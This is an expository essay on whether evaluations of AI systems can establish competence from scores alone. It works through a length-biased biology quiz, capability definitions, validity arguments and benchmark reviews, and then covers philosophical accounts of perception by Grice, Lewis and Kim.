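# Can evaluations establish competence in AI systems without checking how the answers were produced?

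## What a test score is meant to show about an AI system

People who build, study or regulate AI systems learn what those systems can do mainly by testing them. In an evaluation, an evaluator gives a system tasks and draws a conclusion from its outputs. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of school mathematics problems with an answer key. The conclusion is usually broader than the tasks. For example, an evaluator may conclude from a high score on those problems that the system can do mathematics. But a system can get the same score by giving the right answers for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether evaluators can rule this out with test results alone or must also examine the causal route, the chain of causes that led from the question to the system's answer.

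### A quiz that rewards length

Suppose a biology quiz has 200 questions with four options each. The quiz writers added qualifications to make the right options strictly true but gave less thought to the wrong ones, so the right option is also the longest in 160 of the questions. A system that always picks the longest option, without reading the questions, would score 80%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

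A system that always picks the longest answer needs no machine learning. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of tests of video understanding, gives the method in a few lines of pseudocode: count the characters in each option, choose the longest, and split the credit equally if several options tie. In WMDP-bio, a real benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge, the longest answer is correct for 42% of the questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024).

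It is easy to run several things together when talking about the quiz. The system's output on question 14 is the option it picks, say C. Its score is the number that the scoring rule computes from all 200 outputs. Its performance is how well it did on this occasion and under these conditions, which the score may misstate, for instance if the marking software rejects a right answer in an unexpected format. Competence is a standing ability to succeed at a kind of task across a stated range of conditions. The longest-option system has a high score, and its performance on the quiz really is good. It has no competence in biology. (It does have a competence of another sort, since it can find the longest of four strings every time.)

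In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on particular occasions. Cognitive scientists have since applied the distinction to many kinds of capacity.

Test performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the format the test requires, yet still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

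Whether an evaluation needs to check how answers were produced depends partly on how competence is defined. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". On this definition, a claim of competence is a claim about the inside of the system, so evidence about the inside presumably matters. A looser definition, on which competence is a standing ability to succeed, leaves open whether anyone needs to look inside the system to establish it.

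### What it takes to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more detailed account in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model has what they call a "capability" if it would reliably succeed were it to try. More exactly, a model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries where the best explanation of its output is that the output aims at the task.

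The evaluator first has to define the task by choosing the queries and deciding what counts as success. For the quiz, these are the 200 questions and the answer key. If either is poorly chosen, the rest of the evaluation is unreliable, however the model behaves.

In the phrase "at least one set of background conditions", the conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure that selects words from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin treat these as circumstances of the test, and identify the model itself with its parameters and architecture. On their account, a model that fails under one prompt and succeeds under another therefore has the capability, even though its performance under the first prompt didn't show it.

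The word "reliably" excludes single lucky hits. For example, a hypothetical program called UNIFORM ignores its input and prints random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It could print any right answer on some run, but nobody would call that a capability.

The remaining clause, about aiming at the task, is meant to exclude success that is reliable but coincidental. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has not added the numbers. When Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to do the task, they mean only that aiming at the task explains the output better than any rival account does.

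Under one proposed behavioural test, an output counts as an attempt at the task if the model changes its answer when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and keeps its answer when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model that adds should give a different number when the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, but the same number when the evaluator replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". The changes must be ones the model could meet in actual use.

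The system that always picks the longest option fails both parts of the criterion. If we reword a question so that a different option becomes correct but leave the four options unchanged, its pick stays the same. If we pad a wrong option with empty words until it is the longest, the system switches to that option. So none of its 200 answers, including the 160 correct ones, is an attempt at biology.

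The definition requires the system to succeed whenever it tries. The system never tries, so it never fails while trying and, oddly, meets the definition if we read it literally. Harding and Sharadin discuss a related case, in which safety training worked so perfectly that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, though most people would say that the training had removed the ability. They mention a fix from the literature on human abilities, which requires that some action be practically available to the model such that, if the model tried that action, it would typically do the task. This seems to make things worse for the quiz, because picking the longest option is available to the system and typically yields the right answer.

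Harding and Sharadin's practical protocol works better here than the definition. The evaluator discards every output that is not an attempt and judges the model on the rest, and they warn against trusting a verdict based on a narrow range of attempts. In this case there are no attempts left to judge. It is reasonable to conclude that the quiz gives no evidence either way about the system's knowledge of biology, because under another prompt the same system might stop choosing answers by length and answer from knowledge.

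They also acknowledge that a test that uses only behaviour cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the evaluator has few if any irrelevant changes to try. Behaviour is also never enough to fully determine which explanation of an output is best. In such cases, they say, the evaluator may have to examine the model's internal states and intervene on them.

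### The assumptions between a score and a claim

Harding and Sharadin give an account of the thing that an evaluator wants to establish. The step from a score to that thing is a separate matter, and psychologists and educational testers worked on it long before there were language models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt their methods to machine learning. They put the central idea in one line:

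M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measurement, which is the scores that a set of models F obtained on a benchmark. A stands for assumptions and I for the inference that somebody wants to draw. Drawing the inference requires both the measurement and the assumptions, because the measurement alone supports very little. On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores rather than to the test itself, since the same scores can support one interpretation but not another.

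A validity argument explicitly states the reasoning from a score to a claim, including its assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe four steps. The evaluator first states the intended inference and its scope, then identifies the conditions under which it would hold. The evaluator next presents the evidence for and against each condition, and finally narrows the inference to what the evidence supports, repeating the process if necessary.

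Suppose someone wants to infer from the 80% on the biology quiz that the system will score about as well on similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this a generalization inference, and they give sufficient conditions for it:

- The questions are independent of the system, so that, for example, nobody used them to train it.
- They are independent draws from one and the same population of questions.
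- There are enough of them.

If the 200 questions are a random sample from a large stock written by the same people, the longest-option system's score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. Its score on the full stock is therefore very probably between 74% and 86%. This inference is sound even though the system never reads a question, and the system will keep scoring well on questions from that stock.

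The claim that a system "understands biology" needs much more support. The score would have to hold up on other biology tests, written by other people and in other formats, and other ways of scoring would have to give similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as extrapolation. The questions would also have to capture what matters in the subject and cover its range, and the scoring rule would have to reflect success at it, which they call conceptualization. For hidden traits such as understanding, they also require a theory that explains how the trait relates to other traits, and a test that samples the behaviour the theory ties to it. They do not think anyone is close to meeting this requirement for language models, since it is unclear how the models' "cognition" works and whether it resembles human cognition at all.

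In the quiz example, the argument fails at extrapolation. The system's score drops to chance on a second biology quiz whose options are all the same length. Test theorists call it construct irrelevance when something other than the intended trait affects the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that it is hard to detect because it can raise or lower scores.

When a test score doesn't support a broad conclusion, it may still support a narrower, useful one. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main contest in image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the data set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a poor guide to absolute error rates in general image classification but a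 fairly good guide to which model is better. Using scores only to rank systems would not work for the biology quiz, because a system that knew enough biology to answer 70% of the questions, and ignored the length of the answers, would rank below one that knew no biology and chose answers by length.

### How often benchmark authors supply the argument

Most benchmark papers leave out at least part of this reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and kept 445. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and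 scoring rules it used, and the claims the paper based on the results. The review examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, either because the concept has many possible definitions or because it has no clear one ("harmlessness" is an example). Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Readily accessible data sets supplied all the questions in 12.3% of the papers and some of them in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

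The low figure for statistics is perhaps the most surprising, because it concerns the easiest inference, which is how well a score would hold up on similar questions. Without some estimate of uncertainty, a reader cannot judge that, let alone what the score shows about reasoning. The 53.4% counts all papers that argued for validity, whether or not their arguments were sound.

The review has limits, most of which Bean and colleagues acknowledge. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and for the 46 papers that two people coded, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages are therefore best treated as rough, though even fairly large errors in them would not change the general picture.

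Bean and colleagues also examine in detail GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, though they think contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, has probably inflated scores over time. They are more cautious about treating the scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". Solving these problems differs from reasoning logically in the same way that scoring well on similar biology questions differs from understanding biology. In their advice on contamination, they remark that how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer for many of the things benchmarks target.

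### Three ways of checking the causal route

"Checking the process" can mean quite different activities, which need different access and can give different verdicts on the same system.

An evaluator can vary a question and see how the answers change. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) does this by changing the length of the options. In a question about the capital of France, one version adds a description of the city's charms to the right option, Paris, and another lengthens the Berlin option instead. The added words are not supposed to help with the answer. *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses a similar edit to repair a medical test in which some right options were longer than all the others. It has a language model rewrite one or two wrong options until at least one is clearly longer than the right one, with instructions to leave the question unchanged if no edit is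 safe. This caution is warranted because a few extra words in a medical option can make a false statement true.

If an evaluator did this to every question in the biology quiz, the longest-option system would fall from 80% to zero. The evaluator needs nothing from the developer except permission to ask questions, but the method only detects reliance on features the evaluator thought to vary. A system that had memorised the answer key might recognise each question, ignore the padding and keep its perfect score.

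The evaluator can also examine the computation that produced the answer. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes both pictures and text, as it answered 200 questions whose right option was shorter than a wrong one. The model processes its input in a series of layers, and the study decoded the internal state at each layer as if it were the final one to estimate how strongly the model favoured the long wrong option at that point. The early layers showed almost no preference. A steady preference for the long option began at layer 14, and the answer was typically settled by layer 24. The preference therefore appeared during the model's internal processing, before it produced any text. However, this pattern may accompany the answer without causing it. To show that it is a cause, an experimenter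 has to change the internal activity and see whether the answer changes too.

An evaluator can also trace the training history to find out where the system got its answers or habits. The main worry is contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect a mix of memorised questions and answers, genuine generalization from the training data, and reliance on surface patterns. It compares a model trained on a benchmark to a student who received the exam questions in advance. Evidence from the training history would expose the memoriser that the padded options failed to detect. It would be less useful for establishing how a model answered a particular question, since the model may have seen the question in training and still worked out the answer afresh. It is also hard to get, because many developers keep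 their training data private.

The three kinds of evidence are often mixed. The layer-by-layer study attributes length bias to a statistical tendency learned in training. It supports this claim about the models' history with behavioural evidence, namely that the bias persists across models, data sets and model sizes.

### The question and the main answers to it

An evaluation might establish competence from a system's answers alone, or the evaluator might also have to check what caused them. A middle position is possible, because the evaluator can check the cause by varying the question, which requires only more answers.

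One answer is that scores are enough to establish competence. Researchers more often assume this than state it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report benchmark results as though they were the same thing as capabilities. Some do state it as a definition. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and deliberately takes no position on the mechanisms behind it. By that definition, the longest-option system is capable of scoring 80% on this quiz, and whether it knows biology is a question for another protocol. The measurement tradition has a more demanding version, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as treating a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success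 across tasks. The evaluator still uses only scores as evidence, but estimates the system's level separately from the difficulty of each question, and the estimate has to predict results on questions outside the original benchmark.

Others hold that scores are enough to establish competence if they come from controlled variations. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed test with a generator that produces problems of one type over a range of settings, together with rewordings that leave the right answer unchanged. The paper treats answering correctly across all of them as a necessary condition for competence, so a model that fails lacks the competence. Concluding that a model is competent because it passed requires the stronger claim that success across a wide enough set of variations is also sufficient. Harding and Sharadin's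 behavioural test also fits this view, although they allow that it will sometimes not be enough.

The remaining answer is that claims of competence need evidence about a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that good test performance supports a claim about wider ability only if the model has implemented the right kind of internal mechanism, and that behavioural evaluation cannot identify which mechanism the model has implemented. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on cognitive science to make a related argument that very different systems can produce the same outputs, so successful output is only part of the evidence needed to attribute a cognitive competence. Part of its method is to build plainly non-cognitive systems that match a benchmark result, as the longest-option rule does in a small way for the biology quiz. *Understanding AI from the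 Inside* acknowledges that gathering internal evidence requires access to a model's internal activity and the means to alter it, and that outside evaluators often have neither.

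## Grice's clock on the shelf

Suppose it looks to a person, X, as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there really is one, right in front of X's eyes. Grice (1961) argued in *The Causal Theory of Perception* that X may still not see the clock, because it may have had no part in producing X's correct impression. The shelf case is about vision, but a system that gives a right answer for an irrelevant reason is in much the same position as X.

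### The clock and the pillar

Grice wanted to explain the ordinary notion of seeing an object, which people use without knowing any optics. He used "sense-impression" as shorthand for how things look to someone. He began with a proposal from the philosopher H. H. Price that a person perceives an object if and only if the person's sense-impression causally depends on some state of affairs involving that object. Grice examined separately whether this causal link is necessary for perceiving and whether it is sufficient.

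Grice argued that the causal link is necessary by imagining an expert who can make it look to X as if there is a clock on the shelf even when the shelf is empty. The expert might stimulate X's cortex with some apparatus, or use a technique similar to post-hypnotic suggestion. Suppose the expert does this when a clock happens to be on the shelf. Someone then moves or removes the clock, and X's impression stays the same. Grice thought we would be inclined to say that X had not seen the clock, because it played no part in producing the impression.

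Grice's second example uses an ordinary mirror. It looks to a viewer as if there is a certain sort of pillar in a certain place, and there is one there. But a mirror the viewer hasn't noticed stands in between and reflects a different, similar-looking pillar. Grice said it would be correct to say that the viewer sees the reflected pillar, and incorrect to say that the viewer sees the one behind the mirror. The obvious explanation is that only the reflected pillar affects how things look to the viewer.

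In both examples the object exists, it is where it seems to be, and the impression matches it. Only the causal link is missing, so Grice concluded that there is "a good case" for making the link a condition of seeing. He inferred this condition because it best explains our verdicts about the examples, so someone could accept the verdicts and explain them differently. Jaegwon Kim, for example, looked for an explanation that does not mention causes.

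A tester can expose the shelf case by moving the clock and asking X how the shelf looks now, without examining X's brain or finding the apparatus. This shows that the clock is not responsible for X's impression, but it does not show what is, since hypnosis and cortical stimulation would give the same result. The tester also has to move the clock without changing anything else that could affect X's impression. If, in the pillar example, a stagehand moved the reflected pillar to match whenever the tester moved the hidden one, the viewer's impressions would always be correct, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the viewer sees the hidden pillar.

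### Why a causal link is not sufficient

When X looks at a clock in daylight, the impression also depends on the sun and on X's own eyes, neither of which X sees. To exclude them, Price had suggested that X perceives an object only if it is a "differential" condition of one of X's impressions, meaning that a change in it would alter only some of X's visual impressions. The clock is a differential condition. The sun and the eyes are "standing" conditions, because a suitable change in them would alter all of X's visual impressions.

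Grice replied with an example in which someone on a dark night sees several objects at once, each lit by its own torch. If somebody tampers with one torch, only the object it lights will look different, so each torch is a differential condition. Price's suggestion then implies that the viewer sees every torch, even though some may be hidden.

Grice thought it more promising to specify how the object contributes to the impression. The ordinary notion of seeing cannot include light waves travelling to the retina, because many people who have never heard of a retina use the word "see" correctly. He therefore proposed to indicate the right kind of link by examples. On his account, I perceive an object if it helps to cause an impression in the kind of way that my hand does when I look at it in a good light, "whatever that kind of way may be". He left the details of the link to specialists.

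An everyday concept can therefore contain, in Grice's phrase, "a blank space to be filled in by the specialist". If we found a creature with peculiar sense organs and wondered whether it could see, we might well want a specialist to compare those organs with the human eye. We rarely need such help, because we can often tell that many cases involve the same kind of mechanism without knowing what it is.

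The torches show that a tester can find that X's impression depends on something X does not see. But the tester could also observe another difference from outside. If someone moves the clock, X's impression changes to match its new position, but it does not come to match the new position of a hidden torch. David Lewis built his account of seeing on this sort of correspondence.

### Lewis's account

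*Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (Lewis, 1980) discusses cases where the scene in front of someone causes a matching experience, but the person doesn't see the scene. Lewis calls these veridical hallucinations. In one case, a blind man wears a light meter connected to electrodes in his brain. Whenever the average brightness of the scene passes a threshold, the electrodes give him the experience of one particular sort of landscape. By chance, he is facing a landscape of that sort, and it is bright enough to switch the electrodes on. Unlike the clock in Grice's case, the landscape causes his experience, but he obviously doesn't see it.

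Lewis reads Grice as requiring the standard causal process, the one that runs through the eye and optic nerve in ordinary vision. This would exclude the light meter, but he objects that it would also exclude genuine cases of seeing. If we discovered that a few people's visual systems worked on quite different principles from everyone else's, we would not conclude that those people were blind. A good enough prosthetic eye, made of a camera, a computer and electrodes, would also allow blind people to see. We could broaden "standard process" to include these cases, but Lewis thinks we would know how far to broaden it only because we already know which processes someone might see by.

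Lewis also rejects the idea that the difference lies in the track record. A long run of veridical hallucinations is very improbable, but if it happened, they would still be hallucinations. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire, by contrast, might work only in the rare moments when the wire touches its contact, and the wearer would really see in those moments. Lewis says we should ask what would have happened if the scene had been different, and that it is a mistake to ask for a range of actual cases.

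Benchmark scores record how a system answered the questions it was actually given. A long run of right answers makes pure luck improbable, which is useful to an evaluator. But if Lewis is right, what matters is how the answers would have changed if the questions had been different, and even a perfect record is only evidence of that.

His own condition has two parts. There must be a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many subclasses that do not overlap and together cover the whole class, such that:

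1. any scene in the large class would cause an experience that closely matches it; and
2. any two scenes from different subclasses would cause different experiences.

The second part is needed because some experiences match almost any scene. In pitch darkness, the little that a person's experience conveys is correct, but it would be equally correct for any other pitch-dark scene. "Seeing is a capacity to discriminate", and a person whose experience always matched only because it conveyed so little could not tell things apart by looking.

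The condition comes in degrees, since the class can be larger or smaller, the subclasses more or fewer, and the match closer or looser. Lewis accepts borderline cases. He also tolerates failures elsewhere in the range, as in his example of a man who cannot stand the sight of Martians and uses hypnotic suggestion to have the experience of seeing a black cat whenever a Martian is in front of him. The man sees perfectly well when there are no Martians about.

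Agreement between the scene and the experience is not enough. In another of Lewis's cases, a computer monitors the brain of someone who is hallucinating at random, predicts the hallucinations a few seconds ahead, and lights up a screen to match. The experience always matches the screen, but the screen does not cause it, because earlier brain states cause both. Someone who only recorded scenes and experiences would find perfect agreement, and would have to change what the screen shows to discover that it does not cause the experience.

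### The censor

Lewis regarded one of his own examples as hard. A person's eye is working normally, and the scene causes a matching experience in the usual way. But a censor is ready to cause exactly the same experience if the scene is any different. Since the scene happens to be the right one, the censor does nothing.

On Lewis's account the person does not see, because the experience would have been the same whatever the scene. He rejected the natural objection that an idle censor makes no difference and that this is therefore ordinary seeing. He argued that the censor's idleness is one of the factors that produce the experience. That factor would be absent if the scene were different, so we may not hold it fixed when we ask what the person would then have experienced. His deciding reason was that the person cannot discriminate by sight at all.

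Le Catt (1982) disagreed in *Censored Vision*, calling it "a clear case of seeing". According to Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat*, Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat and the paper was Lewis's inside joke. But its argument is serious.

The argument divides the causal process into steps. The scene causes some intermediate stage, perhaps a signal in the optic nerve, and this stage causes the experience. If the scene had been different, the signal would have been different too. Now suppose that the scene stays as it is but the signal somehow changes after the censor has checked that all is well. The censor would remain idle, and the changed signal would produce a changed experience. So the signal depends on the scene and the experience depends on the signal, even though the experience does not depend on the scene. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence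 and counts it as enough for seeing. (If the censor is part of the visual mechanism itself, the paper allows that there is no clear verdict.)

The disagreement is partly about causation. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* distinguishes causation as making a difference from causation as production, and defends a causal theory of perception based on production. Such a theory would presumably support Le Catt's view, because light from the scene does produce the experience.

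The censor also shows what a tester can miss by working only from outside. If the tester puts a clock in front of the censored person and then takes it away, the impression stays the same, as in the shelf case. But here, unlike in the shelf case, the clock caused the original impression. To tell the two cases apart, the tester would have to change something inside the process, after the censor checks the scene and before it would intervene. This matters if the tester wants to know what caused that particular impression. If the tester wants to know whether the person can tell a shelf with a clock from an empty one, moving the clock correctly shows in both cases that the person can't.

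### Hyman's criticism

Hyman (2003), in *The Evidence of our Senses*, argues that the causal theory cannot explain how our ordinary beliefs about what we see are justified. He argues against a claim he finds in Grice and P. F. Strawson that, as a conceptual truth, the things we perceive cause our perceptual experiences. If this claim is true, believing that you see a table involves believing something about the cause of your experience.

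A belief about a cause usually needs evidence, except perhaps when we can watch one thing cause another, as when a boulder flattens a hut. Nobody watches a table produce a visual experience, so the belief that you see a table needs evidence. Grice and Strawson take that evidence to be your impression of a table. Hyman asks what kind of evidence this could be.

The inference from how things look to what they are might be inductive. Hyman imagines someone with severe agnosia, a condition that makes it hard to recognise things by sight. This person could learn by touch or by asking others that what looks like a table usually is one, and the look of a table would then be good evidence. But this requires an independent way to check, and Hyman thinks we have none for our perceptual beliefs in general. Alternatively, we could treat tables as theoretical entities that explain our impressions, much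 as electrons explain experimental results. Grice and Strawson cannot say this, because they hold that we perceive tables directly.

Strawson answered that if it seems to someone that they see a table, then normally or generally they do. Hyman replies that this is necessarily true only in the sense that we would not call people's sight and circumstances normal unless their impressions were generally right. It does not follow that the impression is bound to be a reliable sign for a person whose sight happens to be normal. That would be like arguing that there must be more than seven planets because there must be more than seven if there are nine.

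If this argument works, it is a serious problem for the causal theory as an analysis of the concept of perceiving. It is a much smaller problem for using the shelf case to think about tests, because the evaluator is like the agnosia patient who has someone to ask. An answer key, or the freedom to move the clock, provides the independent check that Hyman says is missing in the general case.

Another of Hyman's points does apply to AI evaluations. Strawson had argued that perception requires a causal link because it must rule out being right by a fluke. In Hyman's example, a spectator at a race sees the sprinter Sally Fleetfoot and takes her to be Sally, unaware that she has an identical twin who also sprints. The spectator does see Sally, but is right about who she is only by luck. So even when an object causes an impression in the ordinary way, the judgement that follows may be correct by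 accident. Likewise, a system could work from the content of a test question and still give the correct answer by luck.

### What people outside philosophy say

The argument from the shelf case begins with the verdict that X does not see the clock. Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2016) note in *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* that even philosophers who reject the causal theory usually accept this verdict. They tested whether other people do too.

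The researchers recruited 140 people, mainly students, through the University of Warwick. They excluded seven with formal training in philosophy and another 65 who answered at least one comprehension question wrongly, leaving 68. Each participant read six short cases in a random order and rated agreement with a statement such as "You see the actual snake" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 10 (agree strongly). In two cases something physically blocked the view of the object, and in two others the interference was in the brain. The remaining two were controls, and the researchers expected people to reject the statement in Elephant and accept it in Tomato.

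| Case | What happens | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A mirror hides a pillar and reflects an identical one | 2.1 |
| Dog | A headset hides a dog and shows an identical one behind you | 2.4 |
| Elephant | You look at a tomato, but a drug makes you experience an elephant | 2.6 |
| Clock | A scientist stimulates your brain, and a real clock happens to match | 4.4 |
| Snake | A drug makes it look as if there is a snake, and a real one happens to match | 4.7 |
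| Tomato | You look at a tomato in the normal way | 9.4 |

People mostly agreed with Grice about the pillar, and about 67% gave it the lowest possible rating. They were divided about the clock, where the most common ratings were 1 (25%) and 10 (15%). For the snake, 22% chose 1 and 21% chose 10. Ratings were significantly lower for Dog than for Clock, and for Pillar than for Snake.

The Dog and Clock cases stated that things would look the same even without the real object, and the Pillar and Snake cases did not, but this made no significant difference to the ratings. That is a little surprising, because moving the clock would reveal this very fact. Participants may have worked it out when it was not stated, or they may not have thought it important. Roberts and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but cannot rule out the first.

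They conclude that people's intuitions strongly support only a "no blocker" condition, which requires that nothing physical stand in the way of the object. A large minority appear to reject the stronger causal condition. On one common view, anyone who has a concept will acknowledge a conceptual truth about it fairly quickly, so the causal condition doesn't seem to be a conceptual truth in that sense.

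The sample was small, and the exclusions removed about half of it. Some participants may also have understood "see" as we do when we say that someone with delirium sees pink rats. *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception* describes this as unlikely, because the statements referred to the "actual" snake or clock, but leaves the matter to further research. Still, participants were divided enough over the clock that we shouldn't assume every competent speaker shares Grice's verdict.

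How people use the word "see" matters little to an evaluator. Someone who says that X sees the clock can still agree that X would give the same report if the shelf were empty, and that the report is therefore poor evidence of what is on the shelf.

### From the shelf to a test question

The clock in Grice's example corresponds to the fact that a test question is about, and X's impression to the system's answer. The expert's apparatus corresponds to a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test but isn't part of the ability being tested. In the biology quiz, the cue is the length of the options. Rewording a question so that a different option becomes correct is equivalent to moving the clock, and the evaluator can do it without looking inside the system.

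The comparison is less exact for the quiz as a whole. The expert's apparatus has no connection to the clock, but an option's length is related to whether it is right, because the writers took more care over the right options. If a different option had been right, the writers would probably have lengthened that one instead, and the system would have picked it. So there is a causal chain from the fact to the answer, and the answer has some counterfactual dependence on the fact. In this respect the system is closer to the wearer of an odd prosthetic eye than to Grice's X.

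Whether that dependence is good enough depends on which alternatives we consider. The system's answers would follow the facts fairly well on other quizzes by the same writers, but not on questions with options of equal length. Lewis requires a large class of alternatives but does not say how large, and the shelf case doesn't help, so an evaluator has to state the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to succeed.

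Moving a clock is also easier than changing most of the facts that tests ask about. An evaluator can replace 23 with 24 in an addition, but cannot make Lyon the capital of France to see whether the system's answer changes accordingly. Usually the evaluator can change only the question. Facts about the world affect the system's answers largely through its training text, and rewording the question doesn't test that part of the connection.

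Grice's blank space is harder to fill for language models than for human vision. Physiologists can say a good deal about how a hand seen in good light produces a visual impression, but no comparable account settles which internal processes would count as a language model really adding two numbers or really answering from biological knowledge. Requiring the process that people use would be risky, since Lewis's prosthetic eye suggests that an unfamiliar process can be perfectly good. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem much as Lewis does, with a behavioural test of how outputs vary.

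The analogy's clearest failure is that Grice analyses single episodes of seeing, whereas competence is an ability that lasts over time. X may have excellent eyesight and have met the expert only that afternoon, so X's failure to see this clock is very little evidence about X's eyes. Similarly, a system that picks an option for its length may still be competent in the biology and use that competence on the next question. Conversely, a person who really sees a clock on one occasion may be unable to see it in dimmer light or from further away.

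Lewis's account is closer to what an evaluator needs, because it treats seeing as a capacity to discriminate between scenes. But he counts someone as seeing even if that capacity lasts only an instant. On his account, a person whose prosthetic eye has a loose wire sees whenever the wire touches its contact, though that person would be too unreliable to work as a lookout.

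## Kim's fortuitous satisfaction and other accounts of lucky success

Philosophers say that an object satisfies a mental state when it fits what the state represents. If a detective thinks of "the person who broke this window", whoever broke it satisfies her thought, even if she has never met that person. Likewise, the clock in Grice's shelf case satisfies X's impression, because the impression represents a clock on the shelf and there is one.

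Satisfaction is fortuitous when a state or an answer fits the facts only by accident. An expert produced X's impression, and presumably somebody put the clock on the shelf. Each event has an explanation, but nothing explains why the two match. Philosophers disagree about what is missing in such cases, and their answers suggest different ways of checking whether an AI system's correct answers are accidental.

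### Contact without causes

Grice thought the missing condition was a causal link. Kim (1977), in *Perception and reference without causality*, tried to do without one. He criticised the theory that a name refers to a thing because a causal chain connects them, arguing that naming something requires some kind of cognitive contact with it. According to his critic, the philosopher Fred Dretske, Kim held a similar view of sight, that I see a particular man because I am in direct cognitive contact with him.

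A view like this would presumably imply that X has no cognitive contact with the clock, which merely happens to satisfy X's impression. This seems right, but it explains little until we know what cognitive contact is. If it means that the impression depends on the clock, we are back to a causal condition. It might instead mean that X knows something about the clock.

Dretske (1977) argued in *Causal Theories of Reference* that what I know about the thing I see cannot determine which thing I see, because it may also be true of many things I do not see. Suppose I see Humpty from 200 yards away at dusk. He looks the same as Dumpty or anyone else would at that distance. I still see Humpty, even though I know nothing that would distinguish him from them.

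Dretske thought this left Kim with two bad options. Kim could deny that I am in direct cognitive contact with Humpty, and so deny that I see him. Or he could allow the contact but give up the idea that it involves any knowledge, which would leave it unclear what is cognitive about it. The objection works well against any theory on which the content of my mind determines which object I see. It is less decisive against someone who takes cognitive contact as basic, though that person still has to explain when it occurs.

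Switching from knowledge to belief doesn't help much. On one proposal, I see a tree, and not the light or my own neurons, because my visual experience leads me directly to beliefs about the tree. Alston (1990), in *Externalist Theories of Perception*, replies that someone who takes a real lake for a hallucination sees the lake without believing that it is there. Defenders of the proposal say that this person at least tends to believe that the lake is there. Alston answers that very young infants plausibly see things before they can form beliefs about them, or even tendencies to believe.

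Dretske's objection has a simple counterpart in multiple-choice tests. If the right options are spread evenly over four letters, the output C is correct for about 50 of the 200 questions in the biology quiz. We treat a particular C as an answer to question 14 only because the system produced it in response to question 14, which is a causal claim. So even an evaluator who looks only at scores assumes something about the causal route. That assumption is easy to check, but it also holds for the system that always picks the longest option, since its output does respond to the options under question 14. It is harder to find out which features of the question the output responds to.

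### What a causal chain leaves open

Bogdan (1986), in *The Objects of Perception*, contrasts two general accounts of what makes something the object of a mental state. On a satisfactional account, the object is whatever fits the representation in that state. On an interactional account, it is whatever the person physically interacts with through the senses. Supporters of the interactional account hope that a causal link will rule out what Bogdan calls "accidental or fortuitous connections" between the mind and its objects.

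His main example of an interactional account is the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's, published in 1957. Chisholm started from the idea that a thing appears to me if it causes me to sense in some way. That idea is too broad, because light waves and electrodes in my brain can also cause me to sense. He therefore required that the thing send light to my eyes, and that nothing reflect the light on the way. When we look at the moon at night, the light comes from the sun, but the moon is the last thing to reflect it, so we see the moon.

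Alston reports that the philosopher George Mavrodes objected to the ban on reflection because it would imply that we never see anything in a mirror, including, presumably, the reflected pillar in Grice's example. Alston thinks Chisholm could reply that his account covers only direct perception.

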